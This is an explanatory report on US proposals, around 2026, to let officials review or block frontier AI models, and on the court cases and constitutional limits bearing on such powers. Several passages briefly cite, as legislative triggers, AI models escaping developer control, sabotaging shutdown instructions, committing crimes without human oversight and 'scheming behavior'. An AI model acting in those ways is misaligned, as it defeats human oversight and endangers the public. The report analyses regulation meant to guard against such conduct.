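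By October, Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that killed or badly hurt over 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Commerce could block the model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend it, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

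Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that officials could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is true, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic's draft covers fewer causes of harm. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Under Anthropic's draft, helping people make nerve gas would not be grounds for a judge to suspend a model.

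Critics also accused Anthropic of protecting itself. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will use rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against anyone. Some evidence supports this. A Senate deal stalled in July partly because Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. A few weeks earlier, Commerce had taken Anthropic's two best models offline.

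Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wants. He agreed that parts of the draft could be better and said the company would revise the passages on state law. He said the aim of the blocking power was to let Commerce, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to stop a model with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reprints his statement.

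Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, offers a fairer criticism, calling the draft pretty reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He adds that someone who takes safety seriously might still want those powers weaker if they did not trust the current administration with them. After June, that worry is hard to dismiss as mere self-interest. But requiring a judge's approval already addresses much of it, so the worry does not explain why the draft's list of dangers is also so short.

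### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed bill so far. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it releases such a model. The bill requires no waiting period between publication and release, so officials may learn the results at the same time as customers.

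Commerce should get some earlier warning about the biggest companies. About every three months, large developers would send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report to Commerce and the company at least every six months. Sending reports to both at once would prevent a repeat of the Boeing 737 MAX case, in which engineers acting for the regulator had concerns that never reached it. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

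The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's release, its internal use or even its development. A model copied or trained in substantial part from it would fall under the same order. The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order expires after 45 days at most.
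2. A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding each time.

If the government misses the deadline, the order ends and the developer can go ahead. Had the bill applied in the June case, a provisional order served on 12 June would have expired by 27 July unless a final order had replaced it. Anthropic was offline for less time than that, but it had no guaranteed end date. Under the bill, it would also have received a written description of the problem and the conditions for lifting the order, and could have seen the information the secretary relied on.

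The developer's protection is weakest at the start. Except on constitutional claims, courts can review a provisional order only if a final order follows. A secretary could therefore take a model offline for six weeks, let the order expire and never have to defend it before a judge. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but six weeks is a long time when competitors may be only a few months behind. The secretary can also pick the hearing officer. Letting a judge review the provisional order after two weeks would fix most of these problems without slowing the first response.

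The bill's definition of a catastrophic risk partly settles the June dispute over incremental risk. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not use that exclusion because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, so danger could not build up through a series of releases that each looked harmless compared with the last. Another clause makes this less clear by counting help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". Under that clause, Anthropic's lawyers could have argued in June that anything GPT-5.5 would do for a paying customer was publicly available.

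To make the finding, officials need a "foreseeable and material" risk that is present or impending, but they don't have to think a disaster is likely. The bill sets no minimum probability, so a 2% chance of a very large disaster might qualify, though a cautious judge could disagree.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, where Bullock works, had argued that the export order on Fable made a federal statute urgently necessary. The clause would not fully prevent another such order, because officials could give a different reason, such as the risk of foreign spies using the model. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

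A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department could act after an incident, for example if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or its unintended behaviour caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These figures are much lower than FRONTIER's, but the incident must already have happened. Officials could order a developer to limit access or disable one ability before ordering it to shut down the whole model. The bill also seems to leave out developers that only publish weights, since it applies to companies that run a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

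### A timely and a late review under the American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make every covered model wait for an NSA review, including a model that has changed substantially since its last review. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, working with the Defense Department and the NSA.

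Suppose a developer plans to release a model in the spring and gives the NSA access on 1 March, along with information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA checks whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

If the NSA finishes on 25 March and recommends stronger filters against hacking, the developer generally has to add them before it can release the model. This might take a few days, and the model could be out in early April. The recommendations are therefore, in effect, binding conditions on release. The outcome is less clear if the NSA thinks no filter would be good enough, because it is hard for a developer to implement a recommendation never to release a model and then release it.

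If the NSA has not finished its review by 31 March, it can extend the period once, to 30 April. If it misses that date too, the developer may release the model, even if the testers have incomplete results that worry them.

Before 2016, American law used the same default for new chemicals, which could be made and sold if the government didn't act before its review deadline. To keep developers from using up the review period by answering questions slowly, the Commerce Department should issue regulations that pause the deadline while a developer owes it information, as merger law does. Open-weight models need a stricter rule.

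The schedule would also be hard to keep. If each of Google's four Gemini 4 releases this autumn had counted as a new or substantially changed model, the NSA would have been reviewing several Google models at once.

### Making release depend on the government

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in the Senate in 2025, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced AI models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, training data, weights and other technical material on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that did not comply could not release their models and would face steep daily fines. As well as weapons, the tests would cover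 risks such as loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to civil liberties.

This gives officials strong power over developers that refuse to cooperate. It is less clear what they could do if a developer cooperates fully but its model does badly. The department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, so Hawley and Blumenthal may have meant to settle that question later.

The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also want developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on the talks. The senators had not published a text and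 were still discussing how much power to give the government. In the same month, Cruz blocked another bill, which would have given a new AI Safety Board 45 days' access to models.

The most drastic proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research, which, read literally, might cover models already on sale.

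| Proposal | What officials get | Who can stop a release, and on what finding | If the government is late | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports and confidential assessments | Nobody | There is no review | In force |
| OpenAI's blueprint | An evaluation by CAISI before release | Nobody | Developer may release | Company proposal |
| Secure AI Development Act | Weights, 21 days before release | Nobody | Developer may release | Introduced in the Senate |
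| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators' warnings within 72 hours | A judge, at Commerce's request, for an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 casualties | Model stays available unless the judge acts | Company draft, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act | Test results by release day; outside assessments every six months | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Order expires after 45 or 90 days | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
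| American AI Security Act | The model and its test results for 30 days, plus 30 more if needed | NSA, if the developer does not follow its recommendations | Developer may release | In House committees |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and weights on request | Energy Department, if the developer does not comply | Unclear | Introduced in the Senate |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | The government, if it judges a model unsafe | Undecided | No text by mid-September |

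### Which agency should decide

Commerce is the most popular choice, mainly because it already has CAISI. Choosing it also avoids creating a new regulator. Less than three months before the June drafts, the White House had told Congress not to create one, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The FRONTIER Act would add an under secretary for AI security, but the commerce secretary would make the final decision on an emergency order and could ignore the under secretary's advice. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, so this arrangement would give a technical official little protection from politics.

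The NSA has staff with security clearances and hacking expertise, but it is less suited to judging biological risk and may want a model's hacking abilities for itself. The Energy Department runs national laboratories with long experience of secret weapons work, though it would have to learn a great deal about commercial software. A new board could hire for the job and have members who serve fixed terms, but it would start with no staff.

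Congress should give only one agency the power to block a model. If the Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act both passed, a developer could satisfy the NSA in April and receive a shutdown order from Homeland Security in May.

### State law

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act wanted a three-year ban on states regulating the development of AI models. Labour unions and consumer groups objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document in which Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

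FRONTIER is narrower. It would override state laws only on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, leaving states free to regulate areas such as child safety and privacy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. The bill does not seem to prevent a state from enacting a ban on dangerous releases like the one in New York's first RAISE text, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. However, a state could not require developers to get its approval after an audit.

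The bill has the timing problem that Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint. Its limits on state law would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The largest would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the first one was licensed. Whether SB 53 stayed in force in the meantime would depend on how a court read the bill's reference to "new substantive obligations". Congress could avoid the problem by overriding each state rule only when the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.

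Cimino defends some federal override by comparing AI with nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal rules already displace state ones. The comparison is partly fair, but federal regulators in those fields can refuse to approve a plant or device. Under Anthropic's own framework, Congress should override state rules only if it passes rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest ones. Anthropic's draft bill does not seem to meet that condition.

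### Which models to cover

Most of the proposals use computing power to decide which models to cover, because developers know it before training starts. Anthropic's framework sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and covers only companies above a minimum revenue or research spending. FRONTIER and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill set the threshold at 10^26. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic's proposal would cover it if it met the revenue or spending minimum, but neither bill would.

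That gap will probably matter more over time, as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. FRONTIER would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a vote of Congress for any new definition.

Warner's bill covers models that do well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so. This standard is closer to what officials care about than computing power is, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until it runs the tests. The two approaches work better together. A law could use computing power to decide which developers must notify officials and run tests, then use the results to decide which models need a full review. Officials should also be able to apply the law to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, as the European Commission can.

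### Private or government evaluators

Participants in the Senate talks have disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft bill would both rely mainly on private evaluators hired by the developer.

Gottheimer says private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the clearances to replace a government review. Khan says that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them all itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry that would depend on those same few companies for business.

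Both proposals are meant to limit this pressure. FRONTIER would license assessors, require them to be independent of the industry and protect them from most lawsuits. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The company's June framework has better ideas, such as a common fund to pay evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases.

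One advantage of private evaluators is that they can stay inside a company for months. Amodei has promised outside evaluators desks, access badges and laptops at Anthropic, and Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Someone who works there every day is more likely to notice that staff skipped a test than an official who gets the model for 30 days. Government testers are better able to check a model against classified threats. A good law would probably use both and let officials act on the findings of either.

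### Prospects in the new Congress

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new members take their seats in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of FRONTIER's sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI agents. But FRONTIER was still in committee in late November, with 11 cosponsors besides Obernolte.

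Democrats will then control both houses, and Trahan is already rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and require disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

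She would still need Republican votes, because Democrats have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Democrats also need President Trump's support. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he said in September that the regulation AI companies were asking for would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and about 31 more in the House to override a veto. The bills with Republican sponsors are therefore more likely to become law than the Sanders–Casar ban.

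Committees may also slow legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. The American AI Security Act alone went to two committees. Supporters can take some encouragement from the formation of a bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members, and from the possibility that Warner will become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. A law giving officials early access to models seems fairly likely to attract support from both parties. A power to block models is harder to pass, because Democrats would be giving it to an administration that many of them distrust.

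## What American courts allow

If Congress gives officials the power to block a release, a developer will probably challenge it in court. The developer could argue that publishing a model is speech, or that its test results are private property. If officials relied on an older law instead, the developer could also argue that Congress never gave them this power. The closest precedents concern encryption software, hydrogen bombs, films and pesticides, so nobody can be sure how a court would rule on a frontier model.

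### Licences to publish software

Under the First Amendment, courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are bans on speech before it occurs. A licensing official can suppress a work without the public ever learning what it contained. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

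In the 1990s, the government required an export licence to publish strong encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel ruled for him, two to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to each other. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech, and an invalid one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. The opinion is influential, but it isn't binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

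In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for his course, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling is still good law in the four states the circuit covers. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when run, which suggests that "intermediate scrutiny" applies. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

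In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom for a time, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. His reasoning is close to the decision rule for blocking a model, in which a small probability of enormous harm can be enough. However, the government dropped the case after six months, when a newspaper printed much the same information, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

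### Deadlines and judges

Even a justified licensing scheme needs fair procedures. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set three conditions for licensing films:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law allows the ban.
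- Any hold before the court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit.
- The court must decide promptly.

In a 1971 case about customs officers seizing obscene pictures, the Supreme Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and the lower court 60 days to decide. In 2002 it held that permit schemes that apply regardless of what people say, such as those for rallies in parks, do not need all these safeguards. They still need clear standards and access to a court.

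If the full *Freedman* rules applied to AI models, a system like drug approval, in which a model stays blocked if the agency doesn't respond, would fail. Anthropic's draft bill would easily meet the rules because it leaves the decision to block a model to a judge. The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable because provisional orders can be issued without a judge, and the developer would have to bring any constitutional challenge itself.

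*Freedman* also creates a problem for open weights. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal is the safer default for open weights, but a free speech claim is strongest when a developer publishes them. Congress could address both concerns by letting an agency that is running late ask a judge for a short extension. The weights would stay offline while the judge decided, and the agency could not block them by doing nothing.

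### Open weights and hosted models

Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Weights consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code, and the *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and others learn a good deal by studying them.

The reason for a block may matter more than the format. If officials block a model because it can break into computer systems without help, they are regulating what the software does, and intermediate scrutiny seems likely. If they block it because it explains how to make a virus, the danger comes from what it tells people, and a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the narrowest workable way of serving a compelling interest. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is plainly a compelling interest, so the two sides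 would argue about whether a narrower measure, such as filtering a few topics, would be enough, and whether the information was already public.

Offering a model as a service looks less like publishing, since the developer keeps the weights and sells only the use of the model. But users receive text, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a social media platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that would still be true if the platform left the choice to an AI.

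*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably the government's best recent precedent. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American service. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of keeping data on 170 million Americans from China was unrelated to what users said. The justices also deferred to the government's predictions about national security, which would help officials who blocked a model based on evaluations rather than an attack.

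But in the TikTok case, Congress itself made the decision, the company had 270 days to comply, and two courts reviewed the law before it took effect. None of this was true of Lutnick's June letter about Fable 5. The Court also stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow.

Officials can violate the First Amendment even when they phrase a demand as a request. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices requesting their "cooperation" in removing objectionable titles, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as a prior restraint. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about the request to limit GPT-5.6, but it would have had to show both that releasing the model was speech and that the government had coerced it.

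### Handing over test results

A law that only makes developers submit test results does not stop them from publishing anything, so *Freedman* does not apply. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, but courts usually allow governments to require factual information from businesses.

A reporting law is more vulnerable to a court challenge when it requires companies to give opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on how their products might expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept the reports confidential, but the court objected that businesses still had to form and write down opinions about harmful speech. A law that requires scores on hacking tests is therefore safer than one that requires companies to judge whether a model's answers are harmful.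 Catastrophic risk assessments fall in between, though they are mostly about what a model enables people to do.

xAI is testing these limits in a challenge to another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, and California has since asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the case worth following although the law itself is modest, because its constitutional arguments preview later disputes.

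### When using test data means paying for it

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied this rule to safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on tests and submitted the results to the EPA to register its pesticides. The EPA could publish some of the results and use them to assess competitors' products.

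The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
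| After September 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose data under stated rules | No |

The remedy for a taking is normally money, so a company usually cannot stop the disclosure itself.

An AI law should therefore specify, before developers submit anything, which officials may see the results, what they may publish and whether they may use one developer's tests to judge another's model. CAISI's voluntary agreements should specify the same things, because a promise of confidentiality could give a developer a claim for compensation if the government broke it, as it did for the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978. If the NSA received a model's weights for testing and then used the model for its own hacking, the developer would also have a good claim for compensation unless the law had allowed that use.

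Congress probably can't avoid every claim by announcing in advance that it will publish everything. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. Results of tests for weapons abilities fit that description much better than a developer's training methods do, so a law that required publication of the results but kept the methods confidential would be easier to defend in court.

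Lawfare explains that a regulation can be an automatic taking if it destroys all economically beneficial use of the property. A training secret might lose all its value if published, whereas publishing a virology score would do its owner little harm. Developers also have to be specific about their secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge in xAI's case accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found the company's claim too "generalized" and "abstract". Jones Walker points out that xAI's case was also weakened because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. The law firm thinks xAI's claim may be more interesting for systems released before the law existed, since their developers had no warning that they would have to disclose anything.

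### New powers from old statutes

Officials acting without a new law need authority under an existing one, and the Supreme Court has made this harder to find. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine to stop the EPA from using a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's power generation away from coal. In February 2026, the Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

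*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The dispute was about whether herring fishermen had to pay for the observers that regulators put on their boats. An AI agency that similarly wanted developers to pay for outside evaluators would be wise to get explicit authority from Congress.

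These rulings weaken the claim that export control law covers a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot, because a judge would owe that reading no deference. The Defense Production Act would be a similarly doubtful basis for requiring approval of every frontier model, because the act does not mention AI and the requirement could affect an industry worth trillions of dollars.

Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to update the threshold for covered models. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security and foreign policy, and an administration would probably defend a block on those grounds.

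### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's military contracts is the best evidence so far of how courts treat a developer's claim that the government punished it for speaking out. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly confirmed the refusal. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

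Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within three weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found unlawful retaliation. A Pentagon memo had said that Anthropic's risk level escalated mainly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had talked of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, a senior official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

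A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the judges' argument about timing, which was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years but the Pentagon acted only when negotiations collapsed.

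The courts disagree partly because the cases involve different statutes. The statute in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Washington majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, arguing that Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She did not reach the free speech question.

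The two courts read the evidence on retaliation differently. Timing can't settle the question, because Anthropic rejected the contract term and publicised its refusal at almost the same moment. The memo makes Lin's reading persuasive for the wider measures, since a customer who dislikes a term has no need to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with the supplier. The Washington court was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the failed negotiations explain much better.

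If officials blocked a model, its developer would have one advantage over Anthropic, because the government would be acting as a regulator and could not rely on a customer's freedom to choose its suppliers. But the developer would still have to prove that its speech caused the block, and officials could usually point to some worrying test result. Requiring officials to record their evidence before they act would make a pretext easier to detect. Hegseth announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination. Seventeen former national security officials call that sequence a "hallmark of pretext" in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

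Court review can also come too late. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It ruled on the case more than six months after Anthropic sued.

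For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
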